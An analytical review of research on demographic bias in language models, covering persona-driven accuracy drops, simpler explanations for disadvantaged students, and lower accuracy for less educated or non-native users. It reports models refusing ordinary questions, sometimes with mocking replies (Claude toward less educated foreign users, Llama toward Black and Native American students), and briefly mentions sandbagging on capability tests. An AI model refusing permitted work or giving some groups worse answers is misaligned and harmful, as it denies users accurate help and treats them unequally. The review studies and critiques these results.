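Earlier research tested ability more directly, by telling models to adopt a persona and then giving them problems to solve. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models 19 personas, such as "a physically-disabled person", "an Asian person" and "a lifelong Republican". The models answered questions from 24 datasets covering subjects including mathematics, programming, law, medicine and history. For each persona, the researchers averaged the results over three differently worded instructions, each run three times.

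The main results are for the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5. When asked who is better at mathematics, the model answered that physical disability makes no difference. But with the persona of a physically disabled person, it scored on average 33% lower than with that of an able-bodied person, and the gap was statistically significant on 23 of the 24 datasets. With the "religious person" persona, it scored more than 35% below the baseline persona, "a human". 80% of the personas did significantly worse than the baseline on at least one dataset.

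The pattern departed from some familiar stereotypes. The woman persona scored highest, and neither it nor the man or Caucasian persona scored significantly below the baseline. The African persona did worse on only four datasets. Differences by race and gender were generally much smaller than those by disability and religion.

Many of the errors were refusals. ChatGPT-3.5 would say that, as a physically disabled person, it could not do calculations, and refusals like this made up 58% of that persona's errors. But accuracy still differed between paired personas on questions the model attempted under both. On college mathematics, for instance, it scored 39% lower as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter.

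Among the other models, all personas had at least one significant drop in the November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, as did 80% in Llama-2 70B and 42% in GPT-4-Turbo.

Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the drops to deep-rooted bias, but their prompts invited the models to role-play. One told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", and another required "strict accordance with the nature of this identity". Models also do worse in roles that have nothing to do with demographic prejudice. *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that playing a layperson, a young child or a toddler often reduced accuracy. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), a detailed description of a research librarian led one frontier model, but not a second, to hedge and refuse to write code, although the prompt gave no instructions about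 coding.

Even if the model is role-playing, the result is not harmless. The prompt did not say that a disabled person cannot do sums, so a model that portrays one that way must have got the idea elsewhere. The attempts to remove the effect also count against the simplest version of the role-play explanation. Adding an instruction to treat the persona's competence as equal to any human's redefines the role, so a model that was only playing the role it was given should have stopped underperforming. ChatGPT-3.5 still underperformed, and the gap between the atheist and religious personas grew.

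Giving the persona relevant expertise did work, for example by changing "a physically disabled person" to "a physically disabled historian" for history questions. An evaluator who infers ability from group membership should respond this way, because an occupation is information about the individual, but so would an actor given a more specific part.

A persona can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to assumed ability. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2026), models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to evaluate evidence on gun control correctly when the correct conclusion agreed with their assigned politics. A similar effect may explain some of the gaps between political personas in *Bias Runs Deep*, though this is less plausible for college mathematics.

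### Do newer models still do this?

Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, gave models a plainer instruction, such as "You are a female", and asked for only the letter of the correct answer. They compared personas on 18 subjects in four models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o Mini. Of 720 comparisons, five were statistically significant, and two remained so after correcting for the number of tests.

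This is weaker evidence against the 2023 result than it seems. The personas covered sex, ethnicity and migration, but not disability or religion, where the largest drops had appeared. Each comparison also used only 100 questions, too few to detect small gaps. And because the models could reply only with a letter, they could not write that their persona was unable to do mathematics.

In *Two-Faced Social Agents*, Suresh (2025) had newer models answer 28 SAT mathematics questions as personas from different socioeconomic backgrounds. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every question correctly under every persona. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% with low-status personas and 91% with high-status ones, and the gap was in the same direction in a larger test with 45 personas and 54 questions. Among real students, however, those of higher status score higher.

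All three models adopted the personas when there was no right answer, varying their choices about financial risk and college by social background. Their mathematics scores remained perfect with the personas, though harder questions might reveal a small loss of ability.

Harder tasks sometimes produce large drops in performance. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) tested models on multi-step tasks such as card games. GPT-4o-mini's performance fell by up to 19% under racial personas, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy on one card game fell by up to 26.2%. But these are the largest changes among many comparisons, and DeepSeek V3's results changed about as much when the persona was a profession.

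Sometimes a model's score changes whichever persona it is given. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), LLaMA 3.1 8B gained between 8.1 and 12.8 percentage points under each of ten personas, while another model lost five or six points under each. Comparing a persona only with the no-persona baseline would have made these changes look like effects of identity, when most of the change came from adding a persona sentence. Frontier models' scores differed by at most 0.8 points between demographic personas.

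The wording around the persona also matters. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) tested 41 personas on five small open models, using 48 combinations of persona wording, question format and randomness setting. The best and worst personas changed with the combination. Even in the most consistent model, Qwen2.5-14B, only about 47% of the questions that a persona answered correctly in at least one combination were answered correctly in all 48. A ranking of groups from a single prompt may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model's associations with each group.

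## Do models give some students simpler explanations?

Most people who use a model for study ask it to teach a student rather than play one. The model then answers as itself, and its information about the student comes from a description. Auditors have tested this setup by having the model choose an explanation and by having it write one.

### Choosing and writing

In the ranking task, the auditor shows the model several ready-made explanations, usually five, in random order. They range from level 1 (easiest) to level 5 (hardest). The prompt describes a student and asks which explanation suits that student best. The auditor repeats this over many topics and averages the chosen levels to get the mean choice value. If a model picks levels 2, 2 and 5 for low-income students on three topics, the mean choice value for those students is 3.

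In the generation task, the model writes the explanation, and the auditor scores its reading level with three formulas. One of them is the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level:

**grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59**

The Gunning Fog Index combines sentence length with the share of words that have three or more syllables, and the Coleman-Liau Index uses letters per word and sentences per word. All three measures give a US school grade. The auditor averages the three grades for each explanation, then averages the results over many explanations to get the mean grade level.

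This measures prose, not mathematics. If someone split every 30-word sentence in an explanation into two 15-word sentences and changed nothing else, the three scores would fall by about 5.9, 6 and 1 grades, and their average by 4.3, although the student would get the same mathematics.

The formulas are also unreliable for text with equations. When Gupta and colleagues applied them to solutions of mathematics and physics problems in *Compounding Disadvantage*, individual scores ranged from about grade 1 to about grade 31. The formulas may count a page of equations with no full stops as one very long sentence, and a column of short lines as many very short ones. The ranking task avoids this problem when the options are mathematics problems with solutions, because a lower choice then means easier mathematics.

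### The first large audit

For *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg and colleagues tested nine models, three of them in depth, and collected more than 17,000 explanations. They described each student by just one of 27 characteristics, such as "low-income" or "physically disabled". The characteristics covered race, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income.

Bias scores were highest for income and disability and lowest for race and sex. But many of the differences contradicted stereotypes. When GPT-4o chose among news articles written at three levels, it picked easier ones for female students than for male students, but harder ones for physically disabled students than for able-bodied ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B went against stereotypes in every category of the ranking task. When the models wrote the explanations themselves, the results for disability, income and national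 origin matched stereotypes, with all three models giving simpler text to the groups that stereotypes rank lower.

GPT-4o therefore chose harder texts for disabled students but wrote easier ones for them. If it had used one estimate of their ability in both tasks, both sets of texts should have been harder or both easier.

The researchers also described some students as "beginner", "average" or "expert" to check that the tasks measured what they were meant to. The generation task worked as intended, with explanations at about grade 7 for a child, grade 13 for a college student and grade 20 for an expert. The ranking task worked less well, because many models chose lower levels for experts than expected. Asked why, GPT-4o replied that advanced students are best suited to "high-level explanations", so it may have chosen lower levels to give experts an overview. A low choice in this task does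 not always mean that the model inferred low ability.

The same check produced the audit's best evidence that models treat income as a sign of ability. In nearly all the experiments, the models' choices varied across income levels in closely the same way as they varied across beginners, average students and experts. High-income students even had unexpectedly low scores, as experts did.

The content of the explanations changed too. When asked to explain exchange rates, GPT-4o told the low-income student about swapping apples for oranges with a friend, but treated the high-income student as someone who might be involved in international business. These explanations reflect different assumptions about what the student already knows, and reading-level formulas aren't designed to detect that difference.

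Llama declined to choose an explanation more than 90% of the time for Black and Native American students and less than 20% of the time for every other group. Weissburg and colleagues removed these refusals before calculating the bias scores, so the low scores for race leave out the largest racial difference they found.

### What the bias scores are divided by

The claim that income and disability produce the most bias rests on two summary scores. Both start by standardising each group's average within its category:

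**z = (group's average − mean of the group averages) ÷ standard deviation of the group averages**

The standard deviation measures spread. Mean absolute bias is the average size of z, ignoring its sign, and maximum difference bias is the highest z minus the lowest. A score of zero was meant to indicate equal treatment, and a higher score more bias.

Dividing by the standard deviation hides the size of the gap between groups. Suppose a category has two groups, with mean grade levels of 10 and 11. The overall mean is 10.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the z values are −1 and +1, the mean absolute bias is 1, and the maximum difference bias is 2. If the group means were 5 and 16, the overall mean would still be 10.5, but the standard deviation would be 5.5, so the z values would again be −1 and +1. A gap of eleven grades therefore gets the same bias scores as a gap of one grade or a hundredth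 of a grade.

With more than two groups, the scores depend on the relative spacing of the averages, but still not on the size of the gaps. Three groups with evenly spaced averages always score 0.82 and 2.45. The highest possible maximum difference bias also grows with the number of groups, from 2 for two groups to 4 for eight, so a category can score higher just because the researchers divided it into more groups.

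As defined, these scores cannot show that models respond more strongly to income than to race. Dividing by the spread of individual choices instead would bring them closer to showing this. The audit's significance tests, which are calculated separately, do support the claim that models treated groups differently in every category.

Gupta and colleagues describe the same standardisation, but their published figures don't seem to include it. GPT-4o-mini's explanations averaged grade 11.33 for able-bodied American students and 10.57 for disabled ones. Each average is 0.38 from the midpoint, which matches the reported bias score, whereas the formula would have given 1. The published scores can therefore be read as distances from the midpoint in school grades, which makes them more useful than standardised scores would be.

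### Engineering students in India and the United States

Gupta and colleagues extended the design from single characteristics to whole profiles. Each Indian profile combined caste, income, disability, gender, college tier, location, school board and medium of instruction (the language the student's school taught in). The American profiles had race and type of school in place of caste, school board and medium of instruction. They sampled 100 profiles per country from about 5,000 possible combinations.

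The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-OSS 20B. For each profile, a model chose among mathematics problems with solutions and wrote explanations of 71 problems, 50 of them from the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges.

Income had a statistically significant effect in every model, with effect sizes from d = 0.21 to d = 0.81. Here d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual results. The largest effect came from a version of the ranking task in which Qwen played the student, so it fits better with the persona results than with the teaching results.

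The figures for GPT-4o-mini on the entrance examination problems give a better idea of typical sizes:

| Students compared | Mean grade levels | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: able-bodied and disabled | 11.33, 10.57 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| US: high and low income | 11.23, 10.62 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| US: Ivy League and community college | 11.49, 10.98 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| US: White and Black | 11.34, 10.84 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
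| India: able-bodied and disabled | 11.13, 10.63 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| India: high and low income | 11.11, 10.68 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| India: top-tier and state college | 10.96, 10.62 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| India: city and rural | 11.06, 10.76 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

These gaps are all smaller than one school grade, and a reader comparing two of the explanations would probably not notice them. They could still matter to a student who uses the model every day, but neither audit measured learning. Gupta and colleagues also make no claim about which level would teach best.

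The effects were also less uniform than the summary in *Compounding Disadvantage* implies. In GPT-OSS 20B, income mattered mainly for Indian students' mathematics problems, where explanations for low-income profiles were 0.32 grades below average. In the model's other three sets of written explanations, no income group was more than 0.05 grades from the average. The effect of disability changed direction between models. GPT-OSS wrote harder text for disabled students. The researchers treat this as an exception, but Qwen also did it for the Indian profiles, by a small margin.

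Medium of instruction had a modest effect in three of the models (d = 0.14 to 0.26) and no significant effect in GPT-4o. Gupta and colleagues make much stronger claims. They write that all the most complex explanations of the Indian mathematics problems went to students from English-medium schools, but in their own list of top scores, Qwen's two highest, both above grade 30, were for students schooled in Hindi or a regional language. They also report that such students at the most selective colleges got explanations about 2.6 grades simpler than their English-medium classmates did, which is hard to reconcile with an average effect of less than one grade.

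For caste and race, most comparisons were not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. GPT-4o-mini's explanations of the examination problems had the same average for students from the Scheduled Castes as for students outside the reserved categories. Gupta and colleagues had used a large caste gap as a hypothetical example when introducing the mean choice value, but no such gap appeared. Students from the Other Backward Classes, another official category of disadvantaged groups, received slightly harder text than students outside the reserved categories. For race, however, the half-grade gap between White and Black students in the table remained significant after the correction, and GPT-4o-mini also wrote significantly simpler text for Hispanic and Native American students than for White students.

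The racial gaps may partly reflect the sample, which had only 16 White and 17 Black profiles. These were different invented students, not copies of the same student with the race changed, so one group may have had more of some other attribute that affects the explanations. The significance tests also treated all 50 explanations for a profile as independent, although they share that profile's attributes. The evidence is stronger for income, disability, college tier, location and medium of instruction, because the researchers also varied each of them alone and found differences in the same directions.

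### One problem, two explanations

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the results with two of Qwen's explanations of the same physics problem. A lamp and a capacitor are connected in series to a 200-volt alternating supply. The lamp uses 500 watts and has 100 volts across it, and the student must find the phase angle between the current and the supply voltage. One explanation scored grade 18.66 and the other 8.42.

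The first student is a high-income, able-bodied man from a big city who went to an English-medium school and attends one of the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's most selective engineering colleges. The second is a low-income, disabled man from a rural area who attends a state college and belongs to a Scheduled Tribe, an official category for historically excluded tribal communities. His schooling is Hindi-medium in the caption but English-medium in both the printed profile and Qwen's reply. The caption is apparently wrong, so this pair gives no evidence about the effect of the language of schooling.

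The gap in scores also overstates how much the physics differs. Qwen opens the first explanation with a 37-word sentence about the student's background, which raises the reading level. The second starts with a promise of simple language, then defines the lamp, the capacitor and the phase angle. The calculations that follow are the same. Both explanations find a current of 5 amperes, then subtract 100 from 200 to get the voltage across the capacitor.

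That subtraction is a mistake. In this kind of circuit the two voltages peak at different times, so the capacitor's voltage is √(200² − 100²), or about 173 volts. The first explanation still reaches the right answer of 60 degrees because its last step doesn't use the wrong value. The privileged student's explanation scored 18.66, but its physics was no better.

The second student's explanation stopped before the final steps because the researchers capped every reply at 512 tokens and the definitions used up too many of them. Without the cap, he might have received everything the first student got, plus the definitions.

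Qwen's opening remarks are more revealing than the scores. It writes that, given the first student's college and schooling, "we can assume a solid understanding of basic physics concepts", and that he is probably familiar with complex numbers and calculus. This is an explicit inference about his ability, although it does not mention his income, caste or lack of a disability. For the second student, Qwen mentions the rural area and his schooling.

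### Do disadvantages compound?

*Compounding Disadvantage* claims that several disadvantages together produce a larger gap than the sum of their separate effects. The 2.55-grade gap between the most privileged and the most marginalised profiles is several times the size of most gaps in the table. But adding up the separate effects would also produce a large gap between profiles that differ in every trait.

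The researchers tested the claim by adding gender, income, caste and disability in turn to the profiles they gave GPT-4o-mini. The variance of the reading levels rose from 3.77 to 5.31 over the first four of five steps. This doesn't settle the matter either, because each addition would increase the variance even if every attribute moved the reading level by a fixed amount, regardless of the others.

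A better test compares the gap for two disadvantages combined with the sum of the gaps for each. GPT-4o-mini's explanations for Indian students differed by 0.43 grades between high and low incomes and by 0.34 between IITs and state colleges, which adds up to 0.77. Its explanations for high-income IIT students and low-income state college students differed by 1.15 grades. The extra 0.38 could mean that the two disadvantages reinforce each other, or that the students in these smaller groups also differed in other ways.

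The results for caste and disability don't fit the expectation that disadvantages generally compound. Disability lowered the reading level by 1.06 grades for students from Scheduled Tribes, compared with 0.74 for students outside the reserved categories. But the drop for students from the Scheduled Castes was only 0.54, the smallest of any group, even though they are also severely disadvantaged.

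### Is identity standing in for ability?

Both audits asked the model to tailor its response to the student but gave it little information beyond the student's identity. Weissburg and colleagues told the model to choose according to "your estimation of their abilities" and experience. Gupta and colleagues asked for an explanation that suited the student's background and learning level. Giving every student the same explanation would have been fair, but it would have ignored part of the request. These results are therefore weak evidence of how models respond when a student asks for help with a problem and happens to mention a disability.

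Some of the attributes do carry relevant information. Students get into an IIT through a difficult exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry, so attending one is evidence of ability in those subjects. The language a student was taught in is some evidence of how easily they read English, but not of how well they know physics.

Even for college tier, however, the models' treatment didn't track ability closely. Among American students, GPT-4o-mini wrote its most complex explanations for those in the Ivy League, as expected, but its simplest for those at other private colleges. Community college students got text about half a grade harder than students at those private colleges did, and slightly harder than students at the leading state universities did. Ranking these colleges by their students' test scores would give a different order.

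Income is harder to defend as a signal of ability. Richer students do better on average in many school systems, but the profile already includes the college, and income should be a much weaker signal among students who passed the same selection process. Disability is even harder to defend, because the profile gives only the word "disabled", which could mean a wheelchair user or someone with dyslexia. Plainer text might help the student with dyslexia but would serve no purpose for the wheelchair user. Writers often recommend plain language for accessibility, so a model could simplify its prose for disabled readers without judging them less able.

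Comparing the two tasks helps separate these explanations. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini wrote text 0.62 grades simpler for disabled Indian students than for able-bodied ones. But when it chose problems as a teacher, the two groups differed by only about 0.09 of a level on a five-level scale. The pattern for income was similar, with a gap of 0.77 grades in the writing and very little in the choices. The model seems to have changed its language for these students more than its estimate of what mathematics they could handle. The evidence is not strong, since with 700 choices the true difference for disability could be as large as 0.3 of a level.

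In other cases the models chose different mathematics for different students. When GPT-4o-mini acted as a teacher of American students, it picked an average level of 2.37 for Ivy League students and 1.99 for community college students. Qwen's choices for high-income American students averaged 0.42 levels above its overall mean of 1.77. These differences are better candidates for capability inference than any reading-level score, and Qwen's is more troubling because it is based on income.

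The IIT students offer another partial test. If a model used disability as a proxy for ability, the effect should be smaller among students who have all passed a demanding examination. Among IIT students, GPT-4o-mini's disability gap was 0.68 grades, compared with 0.50 across all the Indian profiles. Either the model made poor use of the evidence of ability that admission provides, or the gap had little to do with ability. The test is imperfect because Indian colleges reserve places for some castes and for disabled applicants, with lower cut-offs, so admission doesn't imply the same examination score for everyone.

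### What would happen if the model saw the student's marks?

A more direct experiment would add a recent test score on the same topic to each profile and vary the score independently of identity. If models use identity because they lack other evidence of ability, adding the score should mostly close the gaps.

The experiment would also let us express the gaps in terms of test scores. Suppose that raising the score from 60% to 80% made a model's explanations 0.6 grades harder, and that, without a score, low-income students got explanations 0.6 grades simpler than high-income students. Low income would then simplify the explanations as much as a 20-percentage-point drop in the score.

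Neither teaching audit told the model anything about the student beyond demographic attributes. Weissburg and colleagues acknowledge the omission and compare their setting to a tutor's first meeting with a student. *HALF* (2025), a broader fairness benchmark, reuses their ranking task with labels for gender and regional origin and also describes the learner only by demographic attributes.

The closest existing test is *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026), in which six models played a school counsellor. They used a four-point scale to answer questions about matters such as a student's potential, suitable courses and likely career. Each student description came in 15 versions, one about "a student" and the others adding a label such as "low-income" or "Asian female". The researchers also varied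 how much else they told the models about the student, from nothing to details such as grades and attendance.

When the description gave only a label, the models rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 points below the unlabelled student's, and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points above. Across the main counselling questions, socioeconomic labels shifted the ratings by an average of 0.31 points and racial labels by 0.15. Adding average grades and attendance to the description reduced these shifts to 0.08 and 0.06. The remaining differences may be largely noise, because they are averages of absolute shifts, which random variation keeps above zero even when labels have no effect.

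We would expect this if the models had been using social class to infer missing information about the student. But the four-point scale may exaggerate the change. If a grade average of 2.8 makes "average" the obvious answer, a model will choose it for every student, even if its underlying estimates still differ slightly.

On one question, adding facts about the student reversed the difference instead of removing it. The models rated whether a student's difficulties came from a lack of effort or from outside circumstances. When the description was vague but positive, their ratings were 0.25 points harsher for immigrant students than for the unlabelled student. When it gave average grades and attendance, their ratings were 0.30 points more sympathetic for immigrant students. But this question is about the causes of performance, and it could be reasonable to infer that a student from an immigrant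 family had faced more obstacles.

Among the models, GPT-5.2 showed the least bias, with a significant overall difference for only one of the 14 labels, working-class. Grok 4.1 Fast showed the largest differences by social class. DeepSeek Reasoner was the only model whose bias did not shrink when it was given average grades, and it still rated labelled students 0.29 points higher than the unlabelled one. But that figure is an average over all the labels, so it may mean only that DeepSeek Reasoner rates any student with a description higher than "a student". Comparing the labelled students with each other would show whether it rates some groups higher than others.

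## Do some users get less accurate or less polished answers?

When a question has one correct answer, giving some users less accurate answers is harder to justify than giving them simpler explanations, which may suit some students. Gaps in accuracy may also affect more people than bias in hiring does. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) points out that people may use chatbots more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's. The paper uses "first-person fairness" to mean fairness towards the user, rather than towards someone the user is assessing.

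### Sandbagging

In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depended on how educated the user seemed. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a test that targets common misconceptions, and put a short biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before each one. The model was less accurate for the uneducated users. Perez and colleagues called this sandbagging, a term that now more often refers to a model deliberately underperforming on a test of its abilities.

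The proposed cause is the part of instruction tuning in which people choose the better of two replies. A rater who wrongly believes that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis may prefer a reply that says it does over one that says it doesn't. If raters with this belief also tend to word their questions in a recognisable way, training rewards the model for telling people who write like that what they already think, and for telling everyone else the truth. To do this, the model has to predict whether the user holds the misconception. That is an estimate of how much the user knows, so it would be a capability inference, though not necessarily one about intelligence.

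*AI Deception* (2023) describes another possible cause, imitation. If badly written questions tend to get worse answers in the training text than questions that sound like a textbook, a model that predicts text will learn to give them worse answers too, without needing to estimate what anyone knows. A base model should already do this, whereas an effect of people's preferences should appear only after instruction tuning.

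Sandbagging is also only one reason why a user might get a worse answer. The studies below bear on four explanations:

- Low estimate: the model judges that the user knows or can understand little, and answers accordingly.
- Helpful simplification: the model makes its answer easier to read. The answer should then be plainer but still correct.
- Misreading: the model fails to understand unusual wording. The loss should then depend on how the user phrases the question, whatever else the model knows about them.
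- Role-play: the model treats a description of the user as a character and answers as that character would.

### Invented users and exam questions

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) tested publicly available models and reported their accuracy without a biography, neither of which Perez and colleagues had done. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all recent when the study first appeared in 2024. They answered 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. A first-person biography preceded each question. The researchers had GPT-4 write most of the biographies by asking for someone "very educated" or "very uneducated", and in some cases they added "and speaks poor English".

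On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than they were without a bio. On SciQ, Claude's accuracy fell significantly for less educated users, but GPT-4's did not. The largest drops were for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

Those bios differed in many details besides education. The researchers therefore also wrote pairs with the same hobbies, interests and similar language, in which only the level of education changed. The percentages of correct answers were:

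| Model and test | No bio | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
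| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Only Claude shows the expected pattern. On SciQ, it was 25.5 points less accurate for the less educated Iranian than for the highly educated one, but the gap between the two Americans was only 2.4 points. GPT-4's scores with a bio did not differ significantly from its score without one. Llama did much worse on SciQ with any of the four bios than without one, and worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. Its TruthfulQA results were the opposite of sandbagging, since it did better with a bio than without and best for the less educated Iranian.

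Llama, like the models whose scores changed under every persona, may have responded mainly to being given a bio, whoever it described. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) found that adding a user profile changed 11 of 15 models' scores on tests of emotional understanding, nearly always for the worse.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also adapted real bios of PhD students, changing the names, countries and universities. With these bios, GPT-4 and Llama treated users from the US, Iran and China almost identically. Claude was less accurate for the Iranians, but on TruthfulQA it did better for both Chinese students than without a bio. It also scored about two points lower on TruthfulQA for women than for men, although only the name in the bio differed.

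Less educated bios from the same three countries produced larger drops. Claude's accuracy on SciQ was about 92% for the Americans, 84% for the Chinese users and 80% for the Iranians. GPT-4's accuracy fell by two to three points for all three groups, so education may sometimes affect it even though it showed no significant drop in the matched pairs.

### What Claude wrote when it refused

Claude refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when there was no user bio. Neither trait had much effect alone: Claude refused 3.01% of questions from less educated Americans and 3.77% from highly educated foreigners. GPT-4 almost never refused, and Llama refused less often for every group than it did without a bio.

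The accuracy figures count refusals as incorrect, so refusals explain part of Claude's drop. In the last experiment, its accuracy for less educated users from Iran and China fell by about 9 points on average over the two tests. Across all the experiments, its refusal rate for less educated foreign users rose by about 7 points. Much of the drop may therefore come from questions Claude declined rather than questions it got wrong.

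Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and judged 43.74% of those given to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. Some refusals were in a mock dialect, and one contained a stage direction about speaking in "simple, broken English". These look like role-play. The bio began "Hello, my name is", the question followed directly, and the prompt didn't specify whether Claude should speak to this person or as them.

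Other refusals do address the user. Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote one in which Claude calls a question technical and "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". This is the study's clearest evidence of a low estimate of the user's ability, because the reply itself describes the question as beyond what the user is likely to know. It is also a strange reason to refuse, since the user's experience doesn't affect whether Claude can answer, and Claude answered the same questions correctly for other users. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may have led Claude to withhold answers that might mislead someone.

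Claude also declined to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia on certain topics, including nuclear power, weapons, drugs, female health and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The refusals on weapons and nuclear power, at least, seem more likely to reflect suspicion about the user's intentions than doubt about the user's ability to understand.

Misreading and helpful simplification cannot explain much here, because the questions had the same wording for everyone and a model choosing from a list cannot simplify its answer. The remaining explanations are a low estimate of the user's ability and role-play, and the refusals contain evidence of both. The bios may also exaggerate the effect, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, because GPT-4's portrayal of a "very uneducated" person is a caricature.

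### Do the results hold up?

No published study appears to have rerun this experiment on current models. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff made the closest attempt at a replication, also in 2024, in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* They put bios of very educated and very uneducated users before 750 reasoning tasks, which they had checked by hand for errors, and tested six models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. Accuracy was about 1% lower with either bio than without one, and 0.1% higher for the less educated user than for the more educated one. None of these differences was significant.

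That is good evidence that models don't generally do worse for less educated users, but it does not refute the narrower claims. If models learn to repeat what people believe, accuracy should fall mainly on questions where many people believe something false. TruthfulQA consists of such questions, whereas most of these tasks tested arithmetic, science or common sense. The bios also varied only education, while Claude's accuracy fell most when low education was combined with a foreign background. The models could also reason in writing before they answered, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues' instructions discouraged.

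More recent studies show that models still respond to stored information about users. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four models saved attributes such as age, occupation and disability. The attributes changed the models' written reasoning, even where the final answers remained plausible. The study did not measure accuracy, because its questions were open-ended and had no correct answer. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes models that answer a factual question correctly on its own but get it wrong once the prompt includes the user's history. These errors need not come from a judgement about the user, since the history may pull the answer towards things the user has mentioned before.

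### Real conversations in place of bios

Kearney and colleagues used real chats to avoid caricatures. They placed each of the 8,011 conversations in PRISM before questions about health, law, politics, state benefits and salaries, and recorded how the answers of Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B varied with the participant's background. In some of these areas, the models' answers to over half the questions differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men. With so many conversations, though, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The largest average gap in recommended salary was just over $400.

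The results on state benefits come closest to a test of accuracy. Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified than to tell men. Each question gave all the facts needed to decide, so a model that says "yes" more often to one group than another must be less accurate for one of them. Kearney and colleagues measured the consistency of the answers but not their accuracy, so we don't know which group got the less accurate answers.

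A low estimate of ability would not explain this gap, because qualifying does not depend on ability. It also would not explain why the models were less likely to advise older users to see a doctor about the same symptoms. The models' political answers also shifted with the user's age, which is closer to sandbagging if the shift reflects a guess about what the user already believes. But the study did not separate the effects of writing style from those of topic or what users said about themselves, and Neplenbroek and colleagues later found that topic predicted such differences better than demographic group did.

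### Changing only the wording

Researchers can test whether phrasing alone matters by leaving out the user's background and varying how the question is written. For *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) had 124 native and non-native English speakers write over 12,000 prompts for tasks with known answers. On the objective tasks, three of five models were significantly more accurate for native speakers, but only by about a percentage point or less. GPT-4o, for example, scored 94% for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers. On a task involving food review ratings, the models did better for non-native speakers, partly because they interpreted native speakers' reviews as more positive than the writers intended.

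The researchers then told the models to respond as if to a native or a non-native speaker. When this label was correct, all five models were significantly more accurate on the objective tasks for native speakers. When the researchers swapped the labels, only GPT-4o and Qwen were still significantly more accurate for the actual native speakers. Both the wording of the prompts and the label seem to have an effect, since swapping the labels would have changed nothing if only the wording mattered, and would have reversed the gap if only the label did. Misreading cannot explain the label's effect, because the prompts stayed the same. A low estimate of the user's ability could explain it, but so could a clumsy attempt to follow an instruction that asked for a different response.

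Accuracy falls much more when the English is very basic. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, used an automated system to rewrite test questions in the style of beginning English learners from eight first-language backgrounds. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 85.7% to between 68.8% and 73.7%, depending on the first language. Severe typing errors in otherwise standard English lowered its accuracy by only about five points.

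The prompts contained no bio, so this looks like misreading. But some of the errors may come from the rewriting into beginner's English, which could have dropped a technical term or blurred a quantity in a way no reader could recover. On a set of school mathematics problems, all four models in the study lost about 19 to 22 points, although GPT-5.2 is far more capable than the two small models among them. Such similar losses would make sense if some of the rewritten problems lacked information needed to solve them.

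Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, tried to guard against this. They had a model rewrite questions and their accompanying passages in the style of 1,200 personas, which combined 100 characters with 12 attributes such as "elderly" or "less than high school-educated". They discarded any rewritten passage that no longer contained the answer. Ten open-weight models then received the rewritten text but not the persona.

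On all three benchmarks, 14 personas were in the worst-scoring quarter for at least six of the ten models, and nine of the 14 were "less than high school-educated". The writing styles with the weakest results had simpler sentences, a middle-school reading level and more expressions of uncertainty, while those with the strongest results were more academic and technical. Qwen-3 32B's accuracy on common-sense questions was 78% for the best group of personas and 73% for the worst, and its accuracy on programming tasks was 18% and 12%, respectively.

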